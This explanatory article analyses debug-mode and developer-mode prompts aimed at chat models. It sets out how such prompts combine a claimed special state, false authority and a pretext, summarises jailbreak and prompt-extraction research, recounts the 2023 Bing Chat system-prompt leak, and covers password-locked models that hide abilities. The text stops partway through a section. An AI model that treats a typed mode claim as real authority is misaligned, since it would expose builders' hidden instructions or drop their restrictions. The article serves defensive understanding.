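# Debug-mode and developer-mode requests to chat models

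## What is a debug-mode or developer-mode request?

A debug-mode request, also called a developer-mode request, is a message telling a chat model that it is in, or should enter, a debug, developer, test or maintenance state in which different rules apply. People who send these messages usually hope to see text that the application hides from them or to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Users were sharing these prompts online by early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and security researchers now list them among the techniques for bypassing a model's restrictions.

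### What a chat model receives

A chat product displays a conversation as speech bubbles, but the model processes it as one long sequence of tokens, which are the word fragments and symbols that software splits text into. The application joins all the messages into this sequence and puts marker tokens between them to show where each message starts and what kind of message it is.

OpenAI has published a guide to the format it devised for gpt-oss, its family of open models. Each message consists of a reserved opening token, a header naming the message's role, a token that separates the header from the content, the content itself and a closing token. There are five roles. System messages set details such as the date and how much the model should reason. Developer messages contain the application builder's instructions and descriptions of some of the tools the model may call. User messages contain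 what the person typed, assistant messages contain what the model produced, and tool messages contain results from tools such as a weather service. If instructions conflict, system messages take priority over developer messages, which take priority over user messages; assistant and tool messages come last. Such a ranking is generally called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses the company's public rules for model behaviour, calls the framework for deciding which instructions apply the Chain of Command.

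The software sets a message's role, whatever the message says. In the first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) stated that the application always sets the role and that the model does not generate it. A message in which a user claims to be the developer is therefore still a user message. Because the names are similar, a user's claim that "developer mode" is on can be confused with a developer message, which is a real part of the format.

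Four more terms recur in this subject. The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that a provider or application builder places before the conversation; in gpt-oss, it goes in the developer message. It is part of the *hidden context*, which is everything the model can read but the user cannot see. The hidden context may also include tool results, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning. OpenAI warns builders not to show users the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, because it did not train that text to the safety standard of the final answer. *Refusal training* teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A *jailbreak* is a technique, or a combination of techniques, for getting a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

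### The parts of a request

Debug-mode requests have two aims. A *disclosure request* is meant to reveal hidden context, and an *unlock request* is meant to get content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce. Both can include the same claim about the model's state.

Suppose a furniture shop has a chat assistant on its website. The system prompt tells the model to recommend the shop's own brand first and not to mention a sale that starts on Friday. A visitor writes that the assistant has switched to diagnostics, that he is on the shop's web team and is looking into a display fault, and that he needs the assistant's configuration as a numbered report. Nothing in the shop's software has changed, and the visitor has only typed a message into the same chat box that other customers use.

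His paragraph contains the usual elements of the method. He claims that diagnostics are running, which implies that the ordinary rules are suspended. He also claims to be on the web team, and so entitled to suspend them. In early 2023 a student similarly posed as an OpenAI developer to confirm a leak of the internal guidelines of Microsoft's Bing Chat. The display fault gives the request a harmless-sounding purpose, as testing, auditing or maintenance would. Finally, he demands a specific output format, a numbered report, which turns a question the assistant might decline into a form for it to fill in. If the assistant complies, the visitor may learn about the sale, but he may also get a convincing report that the model has made up.

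A visitor who wanted the assistant to drop a restriction would keep the opening claim that it is in a diagnostic state but change the request that follows, asking for, say, a rude limerick about a rival shop. People can reuse the claim with one question after another because it contains no request of its own.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, treat a jailbreak as a combination of separate techniques, which they call primitives, and use a set of 67. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can be used on their own. Another 21 are augmentations, such as appeals to false authority and instructions not to refuse, which carry no request and only strengthen the attack. The rest disguise the text or follow up on the model's first answer. A claim that the model is in debug or developer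 mode looks most like an augmentation. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted public prompts instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have patched exact texts that had circulated widely. They found the underlying mechanism to be the part worth reusing. For the same reason, a defender learns more from the parts of a debug-mode request than from its exact wording.

Not every request has all the parts. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a two-sentence developer-mode prompt that names the state and lists what that state permits. The writer of the prompt doesn't claim to be anyone in particular or use testing as an excuse.

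### A vocabulary borrowed from computing

In ordinary software, these words have real effects. On Linux and macOS, a user can type "sudo" before a command to run it with administrator rights if the system's configuration allows it, usually after entering a password. A debug flag can make a program start with extra logging or with some checks turned off. The developer settings on an Android phone provide options that the normal menus hide. Programmers wrote code for each of these switches, and for sensitive ones, the program checks more than the wording of the request before it acts.

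"Jailbreak" has a similar origin. Liu and colleagues trace it to the practice of reverse engineering a system and exploiting its flaws to gain rights that the system did not grant (privilege escalation). They also suggest that sudo-style prompts are rare partly because writing one requires knowing what sudo mode means in computer science. That may be true of the person who first writes such a prompt, but it hardly applies to people who copy it from a website.

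The analogy weakens when "privilege" has to mean something inside a language model. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, use the phrase "privilege escalation" for jailbreaking and are careful to redefine it. A model has no user accounts and no root access in the conventional sense, they write; privilege here is the model's willingness to use abilities that it has but that training or the system prompt tells it to withhold. A sudo command that succeeds changes what the operating system will allow. A debug-mode request that succeeds changes what text the model produces next, while the provider's settings stay as they were. (A provider can also build real modes, but a typed claim does not become one by sharing the name.)

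### How researchers classify it

Liu and colleagues took 78 jailbreak prompts from a website that collected them, between February and late April 2023. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, then settled their differences, and ended up with ten patterns grouped into three types. *Pretending* changes the setting of the conversation, for instance into a game, but still aims to get a forbidden answer. *Attention shifting* changes the task as well, so that the answer arrives inside a translation or a piece of code. *Privilege escalation* tries to make the model break its restrictions outright, and covers appeals to a superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking. By their percentages, 14 of the 78 prompts used privilege escalation. Their trial counts imply that ten of these invoked a superior model and only two a sudo mode, the category most like debug mode, so the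 sample for that category was very small.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families and keeps privilege escalation as one of them. That family has a subcategory called Sudo/Admin Mode for prompts that claim the model is running in a privileged state, such as "developer" or "sudo". The family also includes announcements that the model has already been jailbroken and requests typed in capitals to look like commands. The researchers refined the scheme on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked a small Italian-English model, mostly in Italian. Privilege escalation appeared in 100 of those conversations, compared with 696 for impersonation and fictional scenarios.

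McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, puts developer mode somewhere else. His model, published in August 2026 from the security vendor Preamble, divides an attack into seven components:

- the carrier, or innocent-looking content around the instruction
- the delivery vector by which it arrives
- concealment
- the context-break, which ends the trusted instructions and makes new ones seem to begin
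- privilege escalation
- the payload, or what the attacker wants done
- the return channel through which results leave

Developer mode falls under privilege escalation here too, but as an instance of virtualisation and role-play, grouped with "opposite mode" and requests to act as a virtual machine.

The classifications use the same heading but differ over whether a claimed mode is a kind of pretence. Liu and colleagues counted the developer-mode prompt as one of only two in the collection that did not rely on pretending, because they read it as asking ChatGPT to enter the mode directly. Giarrusso and colleagues also separate Sudo/Admin Mode from role play, which they place in their impersonation family. McHugh, however, classifies a claimed mode as role-play. The prompt that Liu and colleagues printed gives him some support, because it asks the model to *simulate* the mode, which is hard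 to distinguish from asking it to pretend. Other prompts present the mode as a fact and do not ask the model to perform. The category name does not show which kind a study tested, so a reader has to look at the prompts.

McHugh's other departure, which matters more for defenders, is to split privilege escalation in two. *Alignment bypass* defeats refusal training or the limits in a system prompt. *Capability abuse* steers an agent (a model that can act through tools) into misusing permissions it already has, without needing to overcome a refusal. One of his worked examples shortens an attack that succeeded in an authorised test of a multi-agent system. The attacker asked for a transfer to the account-management agent and attached an internal task. In the attached text, the attacker declared an authorisation override and an active diagnostic mode, described the session as an approved security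 check, and then requested a customer lookup with a database attack hidden in the customer number. McHugh classifies the diagnostic-mode claim as capability abuse.

This follows from McHugh's labelling rule, which classifies a fragment by what it does, though it seems inconsistent with filing developer mode under alignment bypass. A fragment that changes refusal behaviour is alignment bypass, and one that steers tools the model has already been granted is capability abuse, so similar words can get either label or both. The distinction is sound because an agent that accepts a false mode may disclose customer records, whereas a chat model only produces text. McHugh presents the scheme as descriptive, though, and expects analysts to still disagree about where one objective ends and the next begins.

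A single request can also fit several labels. Under the scheme of Giarrusso and colleagues, the furniture visitor's claimed state is Sudo/Admin Mode, and his display fault is benign context framing, which belongs to the impersonation family. His place on the web team could count as privilege escalation, which typically includes claiming an administrative role, or as persuasion by authority. The numbered report could also count as "indirect task deflection", because their appendix lists a request for the system prompt in a structured data format under that label. Most of their conversations carried more than one label. A published count for "privilege escalation" is therefore a poor estimate of how common debug-mode requests are, because it includes other techniques and the debug-mode requests it covers were often combined with other techniques.

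Researchers also differ on whether disclosure counts as jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues use the word only for harmful requests, in their case about weapons and cyberattacks. Giarrusso and colleagues set their students nine tasks, including revealing a secret word and extracting fragments of the system prompt, and annotated all of them as jailbreaks. McHugh's components separate these cases most clearly. The claimed mode goes in the privilege-escalation field and the aim goes in the payload field, which has separate entries for extracting a system prompt and obtaining a harmful answer.

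### Persona prompts and prompt injection

The best-known jailbreak of 2023 was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to behave as a character free of restrictions. A debug-mode request differs from a persona prompt like DAN because it changes the supposed state of the system rather than the supposed speaker, and it relies on the authority of engineering rather than on fiction. Giarrusso and colleagues also distinguish the two, describing DAN as fictional framing combined with goal conflict, their term for giving the model aims that conflict with its safety training. McHugh lists persona adoption and developer mode as separate variants of alignment bypass.

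In practice, people mix privilege escalation with pretending. Liu and colleagues collected 14 privilege-escalation prompts, and their figures imply that 13 of them, all but the short developer-mode prompt, also used pretending. If a prompt announces a developer mode and then describes how the unrestricted model in that mode talks and what opinions it holds, it has become a persona prompt.

*Prompt injection* is harder to separate because writers use the term in more than one way. Brodt and colleagues define it as getting an attacker's instructions into the text that a model reads. The attacker can be the user (direct injection) or someone who plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the application later retrieves, making the user the victim (indirect injection). Brodt and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a later step, needed only when the model would otherwise refuse, but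 concede that the boundary is "often ill-defined". Liu and colleagues instead define jailbreaking as a process that uses prompt injection.

Under Brodt and colleagues' definition, a debug-mode request typed into a chat box is also a direct prompt injection. The terms distinguish what the text claims from how it reached the model. Many injected documents don't claim any mode, such as a résumé with white text on a white background asking an automated reader for a good rating. But if someone posted a review on the furniture shop's website saying that any assistant reading it was now under maintenance, and the assistant retrieved that review while helping an ordinary customer, that would be a debug-mode request delivered by indirect injection.

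For gpt-oss, a review fetched by a tool would rank lowest, below anything the customer typed. But Timm and colleagues observe that models sometimes treat tool results as more authoritative than user input, so a false claim of a special mode planted in a document may influence a model more than the same claim typed into the chat.

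## Do chat models have real debug or developer modes?

ChatGPT has a setting called Developer mode, and model providers offer several other settings that change how a model runs or what it can do. Almost all of them are outside the conversation, in account settings or in the software that sends messages to the model, so a user can't turn them on by announcing them in the chat. Text in a chat can change a setting only if someone has written that setting into the system prompt, trained the model to respond to the text, or programmed the provider's software to detect it.

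| State | Who sets it | Where | Can text in a chat change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Developer mode | Account holder or workspace administrator | Settings on the web | No |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Account holder or workspace administrator | Security settings, workspace roles or a menu in the chat | No |
| Developer message | Application builder | API request | Only if the application copies user text into it |
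| Display of Claude's reasoning | Application builder | API request | No |
| Safeguards on a particular Claude model | Anthropic | Anthropic's servers | No, but a flagged message may go to a less capable model |
| Anthropic's refusal test string (withdrawn by May 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic's servers | Yes, but only to force a refusal |
| Debug phrase | Application builder | System prompt | Yes |
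| Trained-in key | Whoever trains the model | Model weights | Yes, for someone who has the key |

### Product settings

ChatGPT's Developer mode connects the model to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an AI application to find and call tools on another server. Before OpenAI introduced the mode, ChatGPT's built-in tools mostly read data, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025). With the mode on, custom tools can also write data, so a user can ask ChatGPT to update a customer's record or book a meeting.

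OpenAI's guide *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls the setting "powerful but dangerous". The account holder turns it on in the advanced settings for apps, then selects the mode and the tools for a particular conversation from a menu. The dangers OpenAI lists all come from the tools: prompt injection, mistaken write actions that destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information. None of the steps relaxes the model's refusal training or displays the system prompt. In this mode, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before write actions by default, and it treats any tool as able to write unless the tool's maker has marked it read-only.

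ChatGPT's Developer mode does include one real debugging feature, which lets a user expand each tool call and read everything that ChatGPT sent to the tool and everything that came back. Tool results are often part of the hidden context, so the mode can reveal some of that context. But the user connected these tools, and the interface displays the data directly, so the user does not have to ask the model for it or wonder whether the model made it up.

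In a company's workspace, employees may not be able to turn the mode on themselves. According to OpenAI's *Build with the Apps SDK*, workspace administrators decide whether to enable it and then authorise particular users. The setting may also be being phased out. By October 2026, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* stated that users could add a server without first turning on Developer Mode, after acknowledging a risk warning for each one. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which subscribers get full access. The Developer mode guide lists full support for Plus and Pro subscribers, while the newer page limits write access to business and education customers and gives Pro subscribers read access only. Users can check whether an account has the mode in its settings, since the chatbot's own answer isn't evidence either way.

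Lockdown Mode, another ChatGPT setting, limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, turns off deep research and agent mode, and prevents ChatGPT from downloading files. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presented it as a "deterministic setting" that administrators control on certain business, education and healthcare plans. It became available to personal accounts later. VPN Central's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Limits Web Access to Reduce Prompt Injection Data Theft*, citing OpenAI's release notes, dates the general release to 4 June 2026.

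Lockdown Mode is meant to stop stolen data from leaving. Suppose a user uploads a document containing a hidden instruction to send her files to an outside address. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says that such an instruction can still reach the model and distort its answer. But software around the model blocks many of the network requests that could carry the data out. Those requests would still fail if the document also claimed that lockdown had ended and the model acted on that claim.

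A user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat using a label beside the text box or an entry in the chat's menu. In a managed workspace, an administrator assigns the mode through a role, and its restrictions apply even if another of the member's roles grants the blocked ability. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that Check Point researchers had bypassed the mode through a flaw in the surrounding application, which OpenAI then fixed.

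### API settings and verified access

Developers' software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). Each request contains the messages and separate fields for settings such as the choice of model. In Anthropic's API, the key that identifies the paying account goes in a header, outside the messages.

A builder can set a developer message in a request to OpenAI's models. A user can't give his own text the developer role by claiming it, but the builder's code can do so by accident. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, an article on the security wiki Hacking the Cloud, lists user input that an application joins onto its system or developer prompts among the places where an attacker could plant text. If the furniture shop's website asks for a visitor's name and pastes it into the assistant's instructions, a visitor could enter a claim about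 diagnostics instead, and the model would receive it with the shop's authority. The model couldn't tell from the role which words the shop wrote.

Some API settings do give a builder a view of what the model is doing. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a builder can request a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is returned in a separate part of the response. If a prompt instead tells the model to write its internal reasoning into the answer, the API may decline the request on models with the relevant classifiers and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic lists requests for running logs of the model's reasoning and for private notes among the common causes, and a debug-mode request could easily include either. A builder who wants to see reasoning for legitimate debugging has to change the setting and remove the demand from the prompt.

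Safeguards can also differ between models. Anthropic sets them for each model and policy area according to what the model can do. Its list of models whose safety classifiers can decline a request includes Claude Fable 5.1 but not Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the only other Claude model that can read Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks, so the two appear to be closely related. The omission suggests that Mythos 5.1 runs with different safeguards, though it doesn't establish that it has none.

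Separate models let a provider offer *verified access*, in which it checks who a customer is and then allows that customer's account to use a less restricted model. The checks can use contracts, identity documents or a list of approved organisations. The provider's servers then need to look only at the account key and the model named in each request. A user who claims in the chat to be a vetted security researcher changes neither, so even if the claim persuades the model, the user is still talking to the same model with the same classifiers.

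A user's message can sometimes switch the conversation to a different model, but only to a less capable one or to another that the builder has approved. If the builder has turned on Anthropic's fallback option and a classifier flags a request, the API may pass the request to a different model. Anthropic then stores the choice for about an hour, so later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute. Someone trying an unlock request might cause this switch without noticing.

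### A test string that forced a refusal

Anthropic once published a debug trigger that worked from inside a prompt, but it made the model less permissive. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a long fixed string that produced a refusal whenever they used it as a prompt. This let them test how their software handled streaming refusals without writing a forbidden request. Anthropic's API can stream an answer, sending each piece as the model generates it. If a classifier flags the answer partway through, the stream stops and the API reports a refusal. In 2025 the refusal came with no explanatory text, and the application had to remove or change the offending turn before continuing, or it would keep getting refusals.

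The trigger worked no matter who supplied it. Frichette pointed out that an attacker could leave the string in a support ticket, a web page or a log file, and any application that fed the text to Claude would stop working. An application that stored the conversation and resent it on each turn would keep failing until someone removed the string. A customer could use the string to shut down an automated compliance check on his own account. An attacker could also learn from the refusal that the application ran on Claude.

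Frichette reports that the string had stopped working by May 2026, and that month's version of Anthropic's guide, *Streaming refusals*, no longer included it. Such a trigger could only stop an answer, so the damage was limited to interruptions. If a published string had lifted restrictions, anyone could have used it too, with much worse results. This is a good reason to doubt that a provider would leave one in a public product, and an even better reason to doubt that it would still work after appearing on a jailbreak website.

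### Debug phrases in system prompts

Application builders can create a debug mode with one sentence in the system prompt. To avoid setting up a separate test system, the furniture shop's web team might tell the assistant to print its instructions and stop favouring the shop's own brand whenever a message contains a certain phrase. This mode is real because the builder defined it, and a model trained on system prompts to do what they say will usually follow it. Any customer who learns the phrase can use the mode too.

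The phrase serves as a poor password. An ordinary login system stores passwords in scrambled form, ties each to one person, limits wrong guesses and lets an administrator cancel a leaked one. The shop's phrase sits in plain text in the system prompt, so anyone who gets the model to reveal the prompt also gets the password. Everyone on the team shares the phrase, so the shop can't revoke it for one person or tell who used it. Unless the shop's own software counts failed attempts, a visitor can keep guessing, and people tend to choose phrases that are easy to guess.

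The method of checking is weak as well. A login system accepts only an exact match, but here the model checks the phrase while predicting what text should come next, so it might accept a near miss or a confident claim that the phrase has already been given. The line in the system prompt may even help an impostor who has never heard the phrase, because it tells the model that a debug mode exists and what happens in it. The shop could avoid most of this by having its server check an employee's login before changing the prompt.

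### Switches trained into a model

A developer can also put a switch in a model's weights, the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output. The hidden context then contains no instruction for anyone to extract. Researchers have built some of these switches to hide an ability from evaluators and others to reserve information for authorised users.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether evaluators could bring out an ability that a model did not normally show. They needed models with abilities they had hidden themselves, so they fine-tuned (further trained) a capable model on two sets of examples. It learned to imitate a strong model's answers when a password appeared at the beginning and end of a prompt, and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The resulting *password-locked model* wrote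 good code or solved mathematics problems for someone who knew the password and performed badly for everyone else.

The password was an ordinary English sentence stating that the problem was special. The researchers put a wrong password in 80 per cent of the weak examples so that the model would not respond to just any odd addition. These wrong passwords included chess moves, random identifiers and comments about swordfish. Language and notation could also act as the switch. In one variation, the model solved mathematics problems well in English with standard notation and badly in Spanish with plainer notation, or the other way round.

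Further training easily unlocked the models. On tasks with long answers, such as coding, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one subject unlocked others, even when each had its own password. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could mark answers right or wrong, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This recovered most of the ability in coding and code criticism, but it worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model then produced too few correct answers to reward.

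Those results matter to someone who can retrain the model, which a person typing into a chat box can't do. They are little help in judging whether mentioning a debug mode could unlock the model's hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist jailbreaks, and thought the models were a poor fit for testing them. They had also hidden the model's skill rather than trained it to refuse, so without the password it just gave worse answers.

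Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, built something much closer to what people hope to find when they type "sudo" or "developer mode". They wanted a single model that would answer, say, medical questions for doctors and refuse them for the public. Their key was a string of ten tokens chosen at random, which made it meaningless and hard to guess. For each protected question, they prepared a detailed answer and a refusal, then trained the model to prefer the detailed answer when the key was present and the refusal when it was absent. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For a protected question with the key, training minimises

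L = −log σ( β log [f(y⁺ | λ, x) / f₀(y⁺ | λ, x)] − β log [f(y⁻ | λ, x) / f₀(y⁻ | λ, x)] )

Here x is the question, λ is the key, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. f is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and f₀ is the probability assigned by a fixed copy of the model from the start of training. β controls how far the model may drift from that copy, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The loss L falls as the preferred answer gains probability and the rejected one loses it. Without the key, λ disappears from the formula and the two answers swap places, so training pushes the model towards refusing the same question.

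The researchers tested three of Meta's Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters. On medical questions, the models chose correctly between answering and refusing at least 99.7 per cent of the time. With the key, they answered about as well as models given ordinary medical training, and their scores on general tests fell only slightly.

A second test protected facts about a tenth of a set of invented authors and left the rest public. Accuracy ranged from 94.75 to 98.13 per cent, but a model that answered everything would have scored 90.91 per cent. Based on the published precision and recall figures, the 7-billion-parameter model answered about 17 per cent of the protected questions without the key, the 8-billion model about 11 per cent and the 13-billion model about 1 per cent. By the same calculation, all three answered less than 1 per cent of protected medical questions without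 the key. Protecting a whole subject seems to be easier than protecting some authors but not others who are described in the same way.

To test whether an intruder could guess the key, Liu, Wang and colleagues tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 random tokens, ten of each length, and reported that every model refused every protected question. This result is hard to reconcile with the leaks in the author test, where the models had no key at all. Guessing was unlikely to succeed anyway, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token keys. The experiment did not include jailbreaks, retraining or prompts claiming that the key had already been given.

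The researchers warn that a stolen key is a more likely problem. They used one fixed key with two levels of access, so everyone with permission would share the same secret, and replacing it would require retraining the model. They also designed the key to go in the system prompt. Users of a hosted chat product normally can't write that prompt, so the provider's software would have to check the user's account and then insert the key. The account check would then control access, with the key serving as an internal signal between the software and the model.

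The two papers show that a model can hold a secret switch, at least against people who don't know the trigger and can't retrain the model. They are not evidence that any commercial chat model has one. An outsider would struggle to rule one out because, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, there may always be a hard-to-find prompt that brings out an ability nobody has seen. But a debug-mode request copied from a website would be a poor way to look for one. Both groups trained their models to respond to a trigger they had chosen, and the words "developer mode" would work only if a developer had chosen them as the trigger.

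## Can such a request expose hidden context, and is the output real?

A disclosure request can work even though the claimed mode doesn't exist, because the model only has to repeat text it has already received. In February 2023, two students got Microsoft's Bing Chat to write out its system prompt, partly by pretending to be developers, and Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine. Models also produce *confabulated output*, invented text presented as their real instructions, logs or settings, which can look just like a leak. Most newer models will describe their guidelines when asked, but many of these descriptions are too general to show what the hidden prompt contains.

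### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. The next day, a Stanford University student named Kevin Liu extracted its system prompt, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). Without claiming any special mode, he told the chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions, then asked what was written at the beginning of the document above their conversation. After the opening rules appeared, he asked for the rest five sentences at a time, as Jeffrey (2023) recounts in *Microsoft's Bing chatbot AI is susceptible to several types of "prompt injection" attacks*.

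The rules gave the chatbot the code name Sydney and barred it from disclosing that name. Others covered the tone of its answers, copyrighted books and song lyrics, and jokes that could hurt a group of people. Willison (2023) quoted a rule that required Sydney to decline if a user asked to see or change the rules, because they were "confidential and permanent".

On Thursday 9 February, another student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer who wanted to improve the chatbot's performance. He told it to print the full Sydney document. The chatbot replied that it couldn't print anything because it could only respond in the chat box, and then wrote the whole document there. Jeffrey reports that it matched Liu's version word for word.

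By Friday, Liu's original prompt had stopped working. He told Ars Technica that he doubted Microsoft had done more than adjust a content filter, and soon afterwards he got the system prompt again by a different method, which Jeffrey identifies as a claimed developer mode. Liu told the chatbot that the mode was on and had restored certain abilities. He included a few facts he already knew about Sydney, such as its code name, apparently to prove that he was a developer. Then he asked it to recite its first five directives as a self-test. It recited them and said it was in developer mode.

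The order of these events is uncertain. Jeffrey shows the developer-mode step beside a post by Liu dated 9 February, the day before Liu found that his first prompt had failed. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* (2023) describes a "developer override mode" as an extension of the original attack and mentions no patch. Liu's claim of developer mode did produce hidden text, but the case is weaker evidence that the claim got around a patch.

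On 14 February, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that the system prompt Liu had revealed was genuine and called it part of an evolving list of controls. BGR reported that Sydney had been the internal code name for an earlier chat experiment. The Decoder reported that the claimed override mode had also produced other internal information, such as possible output formats, and warned that any of it might be invented or out of date. Microsoft's reported statement didn't address that extra material.

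### Why hidden text is easier to obtain than forbidden content

An unlock request has to overcome refusal training, and the model may also lack the knowledge to answer well. A disclosure request asks for text that is already in the model's context, and repeating, summarising or translating text is among the most ordinary chatbot requests. The text also usually looks harmless. For example, a furniture shop's preference for its own brand does not resemble the dangerous subjects that a model learns to refuse.

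Often only one instruction in the system prompt forbids the disclosure, as in Bing Chat. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that such an instruction did little to prevent it. They tried to extract known system prompts from four models and scored each result by comparing numerical representations of the meaning of the extracted and original texts. Texts with the same meaning score close to 1. The average was 0.719 with no protection and 0.676 with one added sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. For Claude Opus 4.5, the score rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. A much longer warning that listed known extraction techniques, including false claims of developer access, lowered the average to 0.587.

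The system prompts were largely standard material about being helpful, safe and honest, so a model that only described how AI assistants usually behave would probably have scored well above zero. Zheng and colleagues don't give a score for an uninformed guess, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining 0.587 came from the hidden prompt.

In another of their tests, on Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request with no special technique reached 0.801 within three attempts. Their full system, which chose among many techniques, reached only 0.756 in three attempts and needed five to overtake the plain request. So when a debug-mode request produces a system prompt, the false claim may have contributed nothing. Sending the same request without the claim, in a new conversation, would help test this.

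### How to tell a leak from an invention

Language models are good at writing system prompts. If a visitor to a furniture shop's website asks for a configuration report, the model can make up instructions to be polite, recommend suitable products and keep customer details private. Most of these would apply to almost any shop, so the report could be largely accurate without quoting any of the real prompt. A correct mention of a sale starting on Friday would be better evidence that the report drew on the real prompt, because the visitor hadn't mentioned a sale and the model would be unlikely to guess the right day.

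A tester can check whether the output is real by seeing if separate attempts agree. Each attempt should use a fresh session, because a model may repeat something it made up earlier in the same conversation. The attempts should also use different methods, since one form of request may keep prompting the same plausible answer. The tester shouldn't supply any of the expected content. Liu's developer-mode message included the name Sydney, so the name's reappearance in the answer proved nothing, although the wording of the directives could still count as evidence.

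Von Hagen's extraction was a good test by these standards, since he used a different pretext and got the same long text. It wasn't completely independent, though. Liu's results were already public, von Hagen's request used the leaked code name, and Bing Chat could search the web, so it might conceivably have found the text there. Comparing the output with the provider's own copy removes that doubt, as does a confirmation like Microsoft's.

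In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) measured agreement between responses to different requests. They wrote five requests asking a model to repeat what it had read, some of which pretended that the model had already begun to comply. None claimed a debug mode. GPT-4 then produced 100 paraphrases, giving 105 requests for each secret prompt. When GPT-4 was the target, the researchers saved money by using only the 15 most effective requests. They reset the conversation after every request.

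To decide whether an extraction had succeeded, Zhang and colleagues used a strict test and a looser one. The strict test required the answer to contain every sentence of the prompt exactly. The looser test calculated

leaked fraction = |LCS(p, g)| / |p|

where p is the secret prompt, g is the guess, and the vertical bars count tokens. LCS stands for the longest common subsequence, the longest run of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A fraction of at least 0.9 counted as success. If the shop's prompt had 50 tokens and the answer contained 46 of them in the right order, the fraction would be 0.92. Invented sentences added to the answer wouldn't lower it, so a successful extraction by this measure could still include some confabulated output.

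An outsider doesn't have the real prompt, p, so they can't calculate what fraction of it an answer contains. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to estimate that fraction from the answers alone, using 16,000 extractions of prompts they knew. For each answer it scored, DeBERTa was also given other answers to requests for the same prompt, because answers that agreed were less likely to be made up. The researchers averaged the estimates over different orderings of the other answers, then chose the answer with the highest average as their guess.

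The researchers tested 11 models from 2023 or earlier on 853 prompts from three collections. By the looser test, the average success rate ranged from 67.9 per cent for Alpaca-7B to 95.2 per cent for the largest Llama 2 chat model, and GPT-4 leaked 86.0 per cent of its prompts. By the strict test, the averages ranged from 42.5 to 74.1 per cent. Guesses to which the estimator assigned at least 90 per cent confidence were right more than 90 per cent of the time on five of the models and 80 per cent of the time on Alpaca-7B.

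These results come from old models tested under easy conditions. The prompts didn't tell the models to keep anything secret, and one collection used ordinary users' opening messages as stand-ins for hidden prompts. But labelling text as a system message doesn't by itself make it secret, since GPT-4 and the Llama 2 chat models still repeated most of the prompts even though their input format separated the system prompt from the user's message.

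Zhang and colleagues also tried commercial chatbots, asking for the hidden text in other languages and translating the results back into English. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they compared the results with a system prompt made public in March 2024. The extractions in several languages agreed with one another and closely resembled the public version, but they lacked three of its sentences and contained one extra.

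The researchers thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the nine days between the published version and their test. The extra sentence, which said that Claude couldn't open links or videos, supports this because the model is unlikely to have invented it in several languages. But the three missing sentences all concerned controversial views or stereotypes, and if the model tended to skip such instructions, it might have left them out every time. Agreement between attempts is therefore good evidence that the text that appears is real, but much weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

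### What newer models disclose

Zheng and colleagues used a coding agent to question 41 models released between December 2024 and January 2026. The agent had 14 techniques for single messages and 14 for longer conversations. One single-message technique was role-play, and the researchers' short example combined a claimed developer debug mode with a claim to be the system administrator.

After each attempt, the agent updated a score for every technique:

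UCB(s) = r + c √(ln N / n)

Here, s is a technique, r is its success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c controls how much the agent explores. The second term is larger for techniques the agent has rarely tried. The agent used the technique with the highest score, so it favoured what had worked on that model while occasionally testing alternatives. It had up to 20 attempts per model.

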